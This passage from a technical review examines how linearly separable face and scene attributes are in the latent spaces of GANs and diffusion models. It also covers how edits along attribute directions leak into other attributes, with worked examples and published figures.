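They also suggested that one word may cover several visual properties. For example, what makes a child's face attractive may differ from what makes an adult's attractive, and a single direction cannot capture both. If so, a better hyperplane would not help, and the attribute would need to be split before fitting.

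The researchers removed flawed images by hand and limited how far codes could be from the average, which raised the figures by making the faces cleaner than a generator's usual output. But the fit was still improving at 1,000 faces for every attribute except masculinity, so more data would probably have raised most of the figures further.

The range of faces matters too, because an attribute that is easy to predict across a whole population can be hard to predict within a narrow group. *Capturing variability in children's faces* compared predictions from Peterson and colleagues' model with new ratings of 500 artificial images of children. The rank correlation was 0.78 for looking White, 0.63 for looking Black, and 0.61 for both gender and happiness, but only 0.32 for age. The model had learned age from faces of all ages, and age varies much less among children.

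### Wrong labels

The quality of a boundary is limited by the quality of its labels. In the appendix to *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) describe fitting logistic regression to 20,000 StyleGAN2 codes to find a direction for skin tone. They first took labels from a classifier trained on CelebA's "light skin" attribute, then from FairFace, a model trained on a more diverse set of faces. They report, without giving figures, that the CelebA labels gave "far worse" results, which shows how much can depend on the labels when the generator stays the same. They also doubt the categories themselves, since neither ancestry nor gender is binary and nobody can reliably determine either from a picture.

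Label errors can also be systematic. Kirchler and colleagues edited faces by hand in an interactive tool and watched the score of a smile classifier trained on CelebA photographs. In one case, darkening the skin and hair turned an uncertain answer into a confident "not smiling", although the mouth had hardly changed. Adding makeup turned the same uncertain answer into a confident "smiling". Other faces showed weak or opposite effects, and some edits also altered the eyes slightly, so these examples don't establish an average effect. The researchers suspect the cause is a pattern in the training photographs, in which female celebrities at public events are more likely to wear makeup and smile than the average celebrity in other situations. A hyperplane fitted to the classifier's labels could reflect its errors as well as the smile, and might still score well because the test labels would contain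 the same errors.

*Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN* (Pinnimty, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) allows a rough estimate of how much labels matter. The team generated 10,000 faces, discarded about 100 flawed ones, and had one member label the rest as thin or heavy. They used classifiers trained on CelebA to label the same faces for gender, age and an open mouth. They then fitted a logistic regression for each attribute, using 70% of the faces for training. They did not set aside ambiguous faces, so their figures are more comparable to Shen and colleagues' accuracy on the 480,000 images than to the figures for the clear ones.

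| Attribute | Accuracy of the labelling classifier on photographs (%) | Accuracy of the linear boundary (%) | Boundary accuracy corrected for random label errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93.5 | 83.1 | 88 |
| Age | 88.6 | 80.3 | 89 |
| Facial weight | labelled by hand | 79.9 | – |
| Mouth open | 82.0 | 75.3 | 90 |

The three automatically labelled attributes rank in the same order by measured separability as by label accuracy. The last column, which Pinnimty and colleagues did not calculate, corrects for label errors. It assumes that the labelling classifier errs at random, and as often on generated faces as on photographs. If a boundary matches the true attribute with probability a, and a label is correct with probability q, the measured accuracy is aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). Solving for a gives 88% to 90% for all three attributes. Under these assumptions, label errors could account for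 the whole difference between gender and an open mouth.

The real correction is probably smaller than these assumptions imply, because classifiers tend to err on ambiguous faces, which are also the ones near the boundary. Even so, a ranking of attributes by separability may partly reflect how accurately the classifiers labelled each attribute.

The hand-labelled attribute has a different weakness, because it rests on one person's view of who looks heavy, with no independent check. The 79.9% accuracy is also only about 20 percentage points better than always answering "heavy", which would be right about 60% of the time because 5,900 of the 9,900 faces had that label.

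### Diffusion models and image autoencoders

The same questions apply to diffusion models, but these have more representations in which to look for a boundary. Preechakul and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the semantic code of their diffusion autoencoder after rescaling each dimension of the code to mean 0 and variance 1. Rescaling does not change which labellings a hyperplane can produce, but it stops the penalty on large weights from favouring dimensions with high variance.

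Most of the evidence for ordinary diffusion models concerns h-space. *Balancing Act* (2024), a study of how to make generated faces less biased, trained linear classifiers there on 2,000 labelled examples. These classifiers outperformed ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the same number of images. This suggests that h-space already organises the attributes in a way that a linear classifier can use. The comparison does not show how close the true boundary is to linear, because a classifier that starts from raw pixels has far more to learn from the same number of examples.

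BoundaryDiffusion, an editing method from 2023, applies the SVM approach to diffusion models. According to *ColorwAI*, it fits an SVM for each attribute and uses the boundary at the "mixing step", the denoising step at which the final image becomes clear, without adding parameters to the diffusion model. *CASL* (2026), a method for interpreting diffusion models, uses BoundaryDiffusion as a baseline. It describes two boundaries for each attribute, one in h-space and one in the noisy latent, both based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The quality of these boundaries therefore depends on how well CLIP recognizes the attribute, just as the quality of InterFaceGAN's boundaries depends on a face classifier.

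In diffusion models, separability also varies with the denoising step, a factor GANs do not have. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) notes that early steps influence coarse attributes and later ones fine detail. The head's outline might therefore be separable at a step where an earring is not, so an accuracy figure for an attribute means little unless the step is also reported.

Zeng and colleagues also used no labels. They took the h-space features that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, produces for a written prompt, and found that in normal use these were unstable and entangled. After stabilising them with an additional model, they measured whether the features for "a doctor" were closer to those for a male or a female doctor, and did the same for other professions. The wording of the prompts replaces the labels in this method and has similar problems. When they replaced "female"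 and "male" with "woman" and "man", the results across professions correlated at 0.92 with the original ones. With honorifics such as "Ms." and "Mr.", the correlation was only 0.72, which they attribute to honorifics being a weaker sign of gender in the captions. First names gave 0.85, and they note that names also suggest an age or a region.

Most current image generators run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, which comes from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and restore them). In *Diffusing in the Right Space*, Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained 86 autoencoders and grouped them into three families. Within each family, the autoencoders restored images about equally well but had been trained with different constraints on the latent space, such as matching the features of an existing vision model. They then trained diffusion models on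 each latent space. Separability was among the properties most consistently associated with better generated images. Training can therefore change how well a latent space separates an image's content, even when the autoencoder restores the image equally well.

Zhong and colleagues used neighbour consistency, the share of a latent's nearest neighbours that belong to the same class, counting only the parts of the image that show the main object. They had first considered linear probing, which trains a linear classifier on the latents, but repeating it for so many autoencoders took a lot of computation. The two measures were strongly correlated across their autoencoders, so neighbour consistency was a reasonable substitute.

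Agreement between neighbouring codes may not be a good guide to linear separability for attributes of faces. The classes in the study were object categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and an object's category affects most of what is in the picture, whereas a smile affects little. If a Gaussian code has 512 numbers and the sign of the first one alone decides whether a face smiles, a hyperplane separates the smiles perfectly. But among 100,000 codes, a code's nearest neighbour shares its expression only about 55% of the time, because the other 511 numbers account for most of the distance. Conversely, if smiling faces form two tight clusters at opposite corners of a square and unsmiling faces form two at the other corners, nearly all neighbours agree but no hyperplane separates the two groups.

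Neither *SCALEX*, which measures angles between features, nor Zhong and colleagues' study reports the accuracy of a boundary for smiling, age or eyeglasses in a current generator. For a diffusion transformer, researchers would have to specify the layer, the denoising step and the source of the labels, and include ambiguous images when measuring accuracy. Without such measurements, the order of the five attributes in Progressive GAN is weak evidence of which attributes a newer model separates well.

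## Moving a latent code across the boundary

The basic edit takes a latent code z, adds a multiple α of a unit direction n, and generates a new picture from the result:

z′ = z + αn.

If n is the normal vector of the smile boundary, moving a latent code by αn should add a smile when α is positive and remove one when α is negative. A flat boundary does not guarantee this, because it only sorts codes into two groups. The edit therefore relies on InterFaceGAN's assumption that the attribute score is a constant λ times the code's signed distance from the boundary. Shen and colleagues write this as f(g(z)) = λ(n·z), where f is the scoring network, so an edit of size α changes the score by λα.

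If an attribute's score were exactly linear in the latent code, every face would respond equally to the same step, and a step twice as long would have twice the effect. Neither can hold everywhere. A probability score cannot exceed 1, so the score for smiling can barely increase for a face that already smiles broadly. The score for eyeglasses, a nearly all-or-nothing attribute, probably stays flat for part of the move and then jumps, at a different point for each face.

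Besides measuring the attributes of edited faces again, Shen and colleagues compared the faces before and after with a face recognition network, to see how far each edit had changed the person's identity (0 means no change). These are the averages for StyleGAN:

| Attribute edited | Rise in its own score, W | Identity change, W | Identity change, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
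| Smile | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Age | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Gender | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

For a score between 0 and 1, an average rise of 0.5 could mean that every face's score rose by 0.5, or that half the faces went from 0 to 1 and the rest didn't change. Age had the least accurate boundary on Progressive GAN's unfiltered faces, yet its score rose most here. The two results come from different generators and latent spaces, so they only weakly suggest that a boundary's accuracy is a poor guide to how well an edit will work.

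The identity figures are harder to interpret, because a recognition network's output may change with a turned head or a pair of glasses even if the person is the same. W preserved identity better than Z for every attribute except pose.

StyleGAN feeds the W code separately to each of its 18 layers, so an edit can also be limited to some layers. Moving the code only in the third and fourth layers raised the gender score by 0.44, almost as much as moving it in all 18. Pose depended mostly on the first two layers. The last ten layers, which mainly control texture, hardly affected any of the five attributes.

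### The distance effect

Edits work best close to the boundary. When Shen and colleagues pushed Progressive GAN faces further along the gender direction, the pictures eventually stopped looking like the same person. They call this the distance effect and put the limit at five units from the boundary. Fewer than one in a million random codes in Z lie further away.

An edited code is unusual because of how much of it points along n, not because of its length. A random code of 512 numbers has a length of about 22.6, give or take 0.7, and a five-unit step at right angles to it raises the length only to about 23.2. Every edited code also receives the same addition, so different people become more alike. Two random codes have a cosine similarity of about 0, which rises to about 0.05 after both move 5 units along n, 0.44 after 20 units, and 0.83 after 50. For the limiting case, Shen and colleagues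 fed the generator n itself, which gives one face for each direction, whatever the starting face.

Shen and colleagues argue that the effect does not undermine their account of the latent space, since the generator almost never receives such codes. That is a fair defence of their description of the generator, but it doesn't help someone who wants to change a person's age a lot while keeping their identity. Shen and colleagues later suggested that long edits may fail because of the linear assumption, and that non-linear edits might do better. Near the boundary, edits in StyleGAN's Z and W spaces looked similar, but a long pose edit changed the person's skin colour in Z and was more stable in W.

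### Filters and patterns

A classifier's normal vector need not be the direction in which the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces differ. Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and treated the weights as a map of where a signal was. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give the example of two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor records none of the brain signal.

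Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the way the signal appears across the sensors. The same distinction applies to latent codes. Suppose a toy code has two numbers, and the second mainly controls the lighting. Within both the smiling and unsmiling groups, each number has variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The smiling group's average is 2 higher on the first number and the same on the second.

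The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), found by multiplying the inverse of the covariance matrix by the difference between the group averages. The second number helps because it can be used to estimate how much of the first comes from variation unrelated to smiling. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number removes that part, which cuts the spread within each group from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the gap of 2 between the averages unchanged. Accuracy rises from 84%, using the first number alone, to 95%.

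The same vector works less well as an edit. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.78, −0.62). Moving a code 2.56 units along it closes the gap of 2 in the first number but also lowers the second by 1.6. This changes the lighting, even though smiling and unsmiling faces have the same lighting on average. An edit that starts at the centre of the unsmiling group, (−1, 0), ends at (1, −1.6), which is further out than about 97% of the smiling codes.

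Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix turns a filter into a pattern. Here the result is (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8), or (0.36, 0), which points along the first number alone. Haufe and colleagues proved that this conversion is unique for any linear classifier. In Z the numbers in a code are independent and have equal variance, so the covariance matrix is the identity and the filter and the pattern are the same direction. The mapping network that produces W can correlate the numbers, so in W the two directions can differ. Anyone with the model can easily check how much they differ by drawing random W codes and estimating their covariance.

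This does not make the pattern the "true" direction, because in a generator the code produces the picture, whereas in the brain the signal produces the recordings. If the generator draws the mouth from the difference between the two numbers, lowering the second number does add to the smile. For Gaussian codes, Stein's lemma implies that the least-squares weights equal the average rate at which the score changes with each number. The filter is then the quickest way to raise the score, and the pattern is the typical difference between the two groups of codes. Moving along either direction raises the score but may also change the rest of the picture.

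### Directions from group means

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the mean code of the pictures without the attribute from the mean code of those with it, which requires no classifier. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that for yes-or-no labels the pattern is exactly this difference of means. An SVM or a logistic regression gives a filter instead. The SVM's boundary depends only on the codes near the gap or on the wrong side of it, while logistic regression uses all the codes but depends most on the uncertain ones.

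When a single direction in Z determines the attribute, up to noise, all three methods estimate the same vector and differ only through sampling error, which can be large. For a balanced attribute whose best hyperplane is right 75% of the time, the difference of means from 1,000 labelled codes will typically be about 52 degrees away from the true direction, so more than half of any step is movement in irrelevant directions. With 100,000 codes, the error falls to about 7 degrees. The 14,000 codes that Shen and colleagues used would give about 6 degrees, because they came from the extremes of the score, where the two groups are furthest apart. Filtering for extreme codes therefore inflates accuracy but greatly improves the estimate of the direction.

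In a space with correlated coordinates, the methods give different directions no matter how many codes are used. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a family of directions that runs from the filter to the pattern. On Waterbirds, an image dataset in which bird type is correlated with background, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern. This is some evidence for the difference of means, but Waterbirds tests image recognition, so the result may not carry over to editing.

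The difference of means, however, also picks up everything else that differs between the groups. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) computed a "smile vector" this way for models trained on CelebA, and found that removing a smile also made faces look more male. This happened because women smile more often than men in CelebA. White's table of labels implies that about 40% of the men and 53% of the women smile. (White's text gives 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the collection.) Men therefore make up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the unsmiling ones. If the effects of the two attributes on the code simply add up, the smile vector is the smile direction minus about 0.13 of a "male" vector.

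White corrected this by duplicating images until every combination of the two attributes was equally common, then recomputing the averages. The edits no longer changed gender. The same method separated smiling from having an open mouth, which are much more strongly correlated. Three quarters of the smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 23% of the others, so the uncorrected smile vector would contain about half of an open-mouth vector.

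Balancing works only for attributes that have labels, and CelebA has no label for brightness. White's vector for removing blur also brightened the pictures, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA were more likely to call a dark photograph blurry. To fix this, White blurred a set of photographs with a filter, encoded both versions and subtracted one average from the other. The two groups then differed only in blur, and the brightening went away. This method can't be used for attributes such as smiling or age, which no simple filter can change.

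### Checking that the picture changes

Even a well-estimated direction may do nothing useful, because a classifier can find a boundary for an attribute that the generator never draws. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, studied generators of rooms and outdoor scenes, and added a verification step for this reason. The first step, probing, is much like InterFaceGAN's, with existing scene classifiers supplying the scores and a linear SVM fitted to the top 2,000 and bottom 2,000 of 500,000 codes for each attribute. For verification, they drew 1,000 new codes, moved each one two units along the normal vector, and scored the pictures again. Their measure is

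Δs = average of max(F(G(z + 2n)) − F(G(z)), 0),

where G is the generator and F is the attribute's classifier.

In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the least accurate SVM was the one for "railroad", and it still reached 72.3% accuracy. Although bedrooms do not contain railroads, the scene classifier gives some bedrooms higher railroad scores than others, so the highest and lowest 2,000 differ in some way, and the SVM separates them by that difference. Some of the 72.3% could also be overfitting. If Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 4,000 codes they used for fitting, a least-squares hyperplane would reach about 65% even with random labels.

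Nearly all the attributes had similar SVM accuracies, so accuracy did not distinguish the editable ones. Ranking attributes by frequency did no better, because the top ones were "no horizon", "man-made" and "enclosed area", which are true of almost every bedroom. Re-scoring ranked "wood" and "indoor lighting" highly, and also identified "cluttered space", which is less common but editable.

The verification step has two weaknesses. First, it counts only increases, so an edit that moves scores up and down at random still gets a positive Δs. Comparing each normal vector with random directions of the same length would correct for that. Second, the same classifier supplies the labels and scores the edits. If a smile classifier responds to makeup, as Kirchler and colleagues suspected of theirs, an edit that adds makeup would pass. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate classifiers lead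 to poor boundaries. A second classifier trained on different photographs, or a sample of human ratings, would make the test stronger.

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Loss for Semantic Editing in the Latent Space of GANs*, found a clearer mismatch between a latent classifier's output and the picture. They tested an earlier method that learns a separate edit for each code, guided by a classifier whose only input is the code. The task was to add a digit to images containing one to three handwritten digits. They set the edits so that the latent classifier classed every one as successful, then ran an image classifier on the pictures. It detected an added digit in 32% of images that started with one digit, 31% with two, and 64% with three.

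The earlier method penalises long edits, so it looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's output. Doubinsky and colleagues point out that this is also how adversarial examples are made, which are inputs altered just enough to fool a classifier. Their alternative learns to move the whole group of codes without the attribute to the region occupied by codes with it, while keeping each move short. On the same task, it added the digit in 90%, 95% and 99% of images.

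The failure was rare on faces, where the classifier-guided method had the opposite problem. Without the penalty, it moved codes so far from the usual ones that the faces became unrealistic before the gender changed.

### When there is a gap between the classes

Straight-line edits can work worse when classes are better separated. In Z, there is no gap between classes along the normal vector, because signed distance from the boundary follows a bell curve that peaks at or near the boundary. Codes halfway between "clearly smiling" and "clearly not smiling" are therefore the most common. Other spaces can contain separate clusters. Suppose two classes form round clusters with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 10 units apart. A hyperplane halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one code in a million. But a straight path between the centres passes through a midpoint five standard deviations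 from both. The generator was trained on almost no codes there, so its images could be anything.

White described a milder version of this in spaces without clusters. In a 100-dimensional Gaussian space, nearly all random codes have a length close to 10, but the midpoint of a straight line between two of them has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations below average. White recommended following an arc instead, and warned of "dead zones", regions that training never reached even though the assumed distribution covers them.

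In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) discuss the gap for conditional generators, which receive the class (such as which digit to draw) as a separate input. They argue that this disconnects the latent spaces of different classes and makes it difficult to move between them, but they do not measure the gap. They aim to produce counterfactual explanations, which are minimally altered images that change a classifier's answer.

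Their method replaces the straight line with a learned path. A flow-matching model, which moves points gradually from one distribution to another, connects ordinary latent codes with a shared Gaussian space that contains no information about the class. To edit a code, the model moves it part of the way into the shared space under its current label and back out under the target label, and repeats this in small steps. On handwritten digits, 98.7% of the edited images received the target label, compared with 82.8% for a method that follows the classifier's gradient through an ordinary latent space and 94.2% for a conditional generator.

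Cao and colleagues also tested smiles in the W space of StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN, with CLIP judging whether each face was smiling. After 5 steps, 70.6% of 1,024 faces had the intended expression, and after 20 steps 99.3% did. They didn't compare their method with others, arguing that existing ones need either a classifier with usable gradients or a retrained generator. But an SVM boundary needs only labelled codes, and they had 20,000. So the smile test doesn't show whether the curved path is better than a straight edit.

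Their experiment on galaxy photographs gives better evidence about how far an edit should go. They trained a weak classifier on 20% of the images and edited galaxies until it assigned them the target label. A stronger classifier, trained on all the images, assigned that label to only 47% of the edited galaxies. Adding 25 steps towards the target class raised this to 82%, but it also doubled the distance between the original and edited images, from 0.065 to 0.132, as measured by a perceptual similarity network.

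## Changing one attribute while holding others fixed

Editing one attribute can change others. When Shen and colleagues made Progressive GAN faces older, the faces also tended to become male, and adding eyeglasses changed both age and gender. The linear model predicts this because, if the boundaries for two attributes have unit normal vectors n₁ and n₂, a step of length α along n₁ changes the signed distance from the second boundary by α(n₁·n₂), where n₁·n₂ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

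### Projection and its cost

Shen and colleagues' remedy is to subtract from n₁ the part of it that points along n₂:

d = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

If n₁ and n₂ are the unit normals to two attribute boundaries and c = n₁·n₂, then the direction d = n₁ − cn₂ satisfies d·n₂ = c − c = 0, so a step along d doesn't change the signed distance from the second boundary. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space with n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8), c = 0.6 and d = (1, 0) − 0.6(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

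This vector has length √(1 − c²) = 0.8. Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0.8, −0.6). A unit step along it raises the signed distance from the first boundary by 0.8, compared with 1 for a unit step along n₁, so the edit has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long to change attribute 1 by the same amount. In general the factor is 1/√(1 − c²), which grows slowly when c is small and rapidly as c approaches 1. At c = 0.95 it is 3.2.

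The extra length reflects how unusual the resulting combination of attributes is. In Z, among codes at a given distance from the second boundary, the distance from the first has a standard deviation of √(1 − c²). At c = 0.95 that is 0.31, so a code two units past the first boundary but still on the second is 6.4 standard deviations from the average code on the second boundary. The generator received almost no such codes in training. Reaching it from that average code takes an edit 6.4 units long, which exceeds the five units at which Shen and colleagues saw faces lose their identity.

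The overlaps that Shen and colleagues measured in Progressive GAN were much milder. The last column applies the formula above to their cosines.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between normal vectors | Correlation between scores in generated faces | Extra length factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.15 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
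| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 | 1.01 |

Projection therefore has little drawback for these pairs. It also extends to several attributes at once, but subtracting each overlap separately doesn't work when the attributes to be held fixed overlap with each other. Suppose we want to add eyeglasses without changing age or gender. Subtracting 0.38 times the age vector and 0.52 times the gender vector from the eyeglasses vector overcorrects, because part of the gender vector points towards old age. For each unit of α, the result moves a face 0.25 units towards "young" and 0.19 units towards "female".

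The correct method removes the projection onto the whole plane that the two vectors span. If N is the matrix whose columns are the normal vectors to hold fixed, then

d = n₁ − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀn₁.

With the measured cosines, this subtracts 0.16 times the age vector and 0.44 times the gender vector, and the edit has to be 1.19 times as long. The extra length depends much more on how strongly the attributes overlap than on how many there are. Holding 39 unrelated attributes fixed in a 512-dimensional space would lengthen an edit by only about 4%.

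Shen and colleagues tested the corrected directions with example pictures. Faces grew older without becoming male, and gained eyeglasses while keeping their age and gender. The pictures are convincing, but there are too few to show how much leakage remains on average.

One reason to expect some leakage to remain after projection is that the researcher has only an estimate of n₂. If the estimate is off by an angle θ in an unrelated direction, projection leaves roughly sin²θ of the original leakage. At 6 degrees, about the error to expect from the 14,000 filtered codes that Shen and colleagues used, 1% remains. At 52 degrees, which is typical for a difference of means from 1,000 random codes, 62% remains.

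The second reason is that the boundaries capture only part of each score. If the linear model held exactly, the cosines and correlations in the table would be equal. They are close, which Shen and colleagues took as a sign that their method identifies the attributes accurately. But the boundaries for gender and age classified only 84.2% and 75.3% of unfiltered faces correctly, which by Sheppard's formula puts the correlation between signed distance and score at about 0.88 and 0.71. If the two scores were connected only through their boundaries, their correlation would be about 0.31 (0.49 × 0.88 × 0.71), whereas the measured correlation is 0.42. This estimate is rough, and errors shared by the labelling network's age and gender scores could account for some of the gap. If it is about right, roughly a quarter of the link between age and gender lies in a part of the scores that no flat boundary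 describes and that projection does not act on.

### Perpendicular boundaries that still leak

Age and eyeglasses were entangled in both the Z and W spaces of StyleGAN, but projection separated them only in Z. In W, the normal vectors for the two attributes were already almost perpendicular, so subtracting the age vector's projection onto the eyeglasses vector barely changed it, and ageing a face still added glasses. Shen and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that included eyeglasses, a coupled "style" it picked up from a correlation in the training photographs.

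Correlations between the numbers in W codes do not explain why editing one attribute can also change another. Shen and colleagues' proof that perpendicular normal vectors give uncorrelated scores assumes that the numbers in a code are independent and have equal variance, as they are in Z. In W, scores can be correlated across random faces even when the normal vectors are perpendicular. But if the eyeglasses score were a constant times the signed distance from its boundary, a step perpendicular to the normal vector could not change it, however the codes were distributed. So the score must depend on the code in some other way.

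If the true boundary for glasses is curved, editing age can add glasses even when the fitted linear boundary looks independent of age. In a toy example, a latent code has two independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the first controls age. The generator draws glasses if the second number is above 1, or if the first is above 2.5, because nearly all the very old people in its training photographs wore them. Only 0.6% of codes have a first number above 2.5, so they hardly influence a least-squares boundary for glasses, whose normal vector is 86 degrees from the age axis. Yet moving an average face three units along the age axis adds glasses. They appear only beyond 2.5 units, where there was almost no data for fitting the boundary.

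The classifier may instead have found a signal that is only correlated with glasses, and missed the part of the latent code that the generator uses to draw them. Under either explanation, the angle between two boundaries cannot show that an edit changes only the intended attribute, so researchers still need to re-score the edited images.

In newer generators, too, changing one attribute can change another. *AttDiff-GAN* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared several face editors, including three that move codes along attribute directions: two based on StyleGAN, and the diffusion autoencoder of Preechakul and colleagues. In the paper's example pictures, all three mistakenly added eyeglasses when they made a face older.

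Huang and colleagues attribute unwanted changes in other attributes to directions that are not perpendicular, and their own system does not use directions. A separate network edits a face's features, a discriminator compares them with those of unedited faces, and a diffusion model then generates the image. Averaged over six edits, 96.6% of its results showed the intended attribute, against 91.6% for the diffusion autoencoder. For ageing, though, the autoencoder did better, at 92.2% against 86.6%. These figures come from a classifier that checks only the target attribute, so an aged face with unwanted glasses counts as a success. The evidence that the new system changes other attributes less is again a set of examples, and the baselines did not include a projected version of the autoencoder's age direction.

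### Single style channels

Another approach is to look for a space in which one number controls one attribute. Wu and colleagues compared three latent spaces of StyleGAN2 in this respect, using 31 attributes and only the top 2% and bottom 2% of images for each. They scored the spaces on three measures, each running from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Measure | Z | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
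| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of predicting attributes | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

W and S are almost equally good for predicting attributes. When the boundary is a hyperplane, this is because StyleGAN2 computes each style value as a weighted sum of the numbers in the W code plus a constant. Any hyperplane in S therefore corresponds to a hyperplane in W, so for pictures generated in the usual way, no hyperplane in S can separate an attribute better than the best one in W.

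W and S differ in which edits they allow. The styles that W codes can produce form a 512-dimensional surface inside the 9,088-dimensional space S. A step in W generally changes every style value in every layer, whereas an edit in S can change one value and leave the other 9,087 fixed, which usually gives a style code that no W code can produce. Attributes can therefore be equally separable in two spaces even if one allows much cleaner edits.

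To find the channel for an attribute, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 generated faces that clearly had it and compared their average style with that of all faces. They ranked channels by the size of this difference relative to how much it varied among the 1,000 faces, then changed the top 30 one at a time to see the effects. For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those 16 the top-ranked channel did. The other ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had no such channel. Gender, black hair and grey hair each had exactly one. Age, which was also a problem in W, therefore has no clean single control in S.

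The method needs few examples. Using 20 faces and searching only the channels that affect the relevant part of the picture, it ranked a correct channel in its top five more than 92% of the time for smiles, sideburns and grey hair. Wu and colleagues determined which part of a picture a channel affects by calculating how strongly each region responds to a small change in the channel. In the face model, 1,871 channels each consistently affected one region, most often clothes or hair.

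They also proposed a measure of leakage called attribute dependency. To compute it, they edit images that lack the target attribute until a classifier's raw score for that attribute has risen by a fixed amount, then record how far the scores for all the other attributes have moved, each divided by its usual spread. The change in the target is fixed because a weak edit would otherwise appear to cause little leakage just because it changed the image so little.

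Wu and colleagues compared methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick, the attributes for which every method had a direction. Single channels had less leakage than InterFaceGAN's directions at every edit strength. They do not mention projecting the InterFaceGAN directions, though this might have made little difference in W. They also reported the largest change in any attribute other than the one edited, and single channels again did better. This maximum can reveal a serious leak that an average over dozens of attributes hides. For example, the average would hardly move if an edit put glasses on every face and changed nothing else.

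The freedom of S is a drawback when editing real photographs, because a search must first find a code that reproduces the photograph. Wu and colleagues found that searching in S reproduced photographs most accurately and searching in W least accurately, but edited pictures looked most natural with W and least natural with S. A search in S can settle on codes far from any that the generator produces, and edits from those codes tend to create artefacts. As a compromise, they trained an encoder to map photographs to S, then refined its output with only 50 steps of search instead of a few thousand.

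### Directions found without labels

GANSpace and SeFa, both from 2020, look for directions without attribute labels. GANSpace applies principal component analysis to StyleGAN's latent codes, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the codes vary most. SeFa analyses the weights that convert W codes into styles and picks the directions that these weights amplify most. Someone then has to move codes along each direction and judge what changes in the images.

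Perpendicularity does not prevent leakage for GANSpace's directions or for the boundaries in W. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, GANSpace's lipstick direction also changed the lightness of the face, and its grey-hair direction aged the rest of the face. The directions of greatest variation also may not match the attributes a researcher wants to vary.

### Straightening the space and following curves

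If curved boundaries cause leakage, one response is to map the latent codes to a space where the boundaries are flat. *Semantic Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (Shukor, Yao and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps StyleGAN2 codes from W+ to a new space called W*. W+ gives each of the generator's 18 layers its own W code. The researchers first fitted a linear classifier in W+ for each of the 40 CelebA attributes and froze the classifiers. They then trained the flow to move codes to the correct side of each classifier's boundary and further away from it. An edit moves a code in a straight line in W* and maps the result back, so the code follows a curve in W+. The generator does not change.

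Attributes were more linearly separable in W* than in W+, as intended. Shukor and colleagues trained new SVMs on the latent codes of 80% of 15,000 celebrity photographs and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 83.4% in W+ to 91.6% in W*, and accuracy on the worst attribute rose from 63.5% to 79.6%. The disentanglement score rose less, from 0.67 to 0.73, and the completeness score rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

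Part of the gain in accuracy may come from overfitting. A flexible enough flow can make almost any set of labels separable on its training codes, and Shukor and colleagues do not state whether they kept the test codes out of training. Even a gain on held-out codes would show only that a non-linear classifier predicts attributes from W+ better than a linear one, because a flow followed by a linear boundary is a non-linear classifier.

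It is less clear whether edits improve in W*. In the example pictures, adding lipstick to a man in W+ made him look female, and making a face male also added a beard. These changes were better separated in W*, but the paper does not re-score the edited pictures. Training penalised changes to other attributes, but the penalty compared the outputs of classifiers that read the latent code. Doubinsky and colleagues' experiment with digits showed how far the output of such a classifier can be from what the picture shows.

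An earlier version, *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (Shukor, Yao and colleagues, 2021), used edit steps of 6 in W+ and between 10 and 15 in W*. Longer steps in W* changed the person's identity and entangled the attributes again, so straightening the space did not remove the effect of distance. The high accuracy in that version also came from a 13-layer flow, while the pictures came from a three-layer flow with an added penalty for changing identity.

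StyleFlow (2021) accounts for the other attributes when computing the path of an edit. Its flow maps between W codes and Gaussian noise, conditioned on a list of attribute values. To edit a face, StyleFlow maps its code to noise using the face's current values, changes one value in the list, and maps the noise back to a code. The path can curve differently for each face, unlike a single direction. The method holds an attribute fixed only if it is on the list, so an edit can still change unlabelled attributes.

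### Fitting a direction with the other attributes in view

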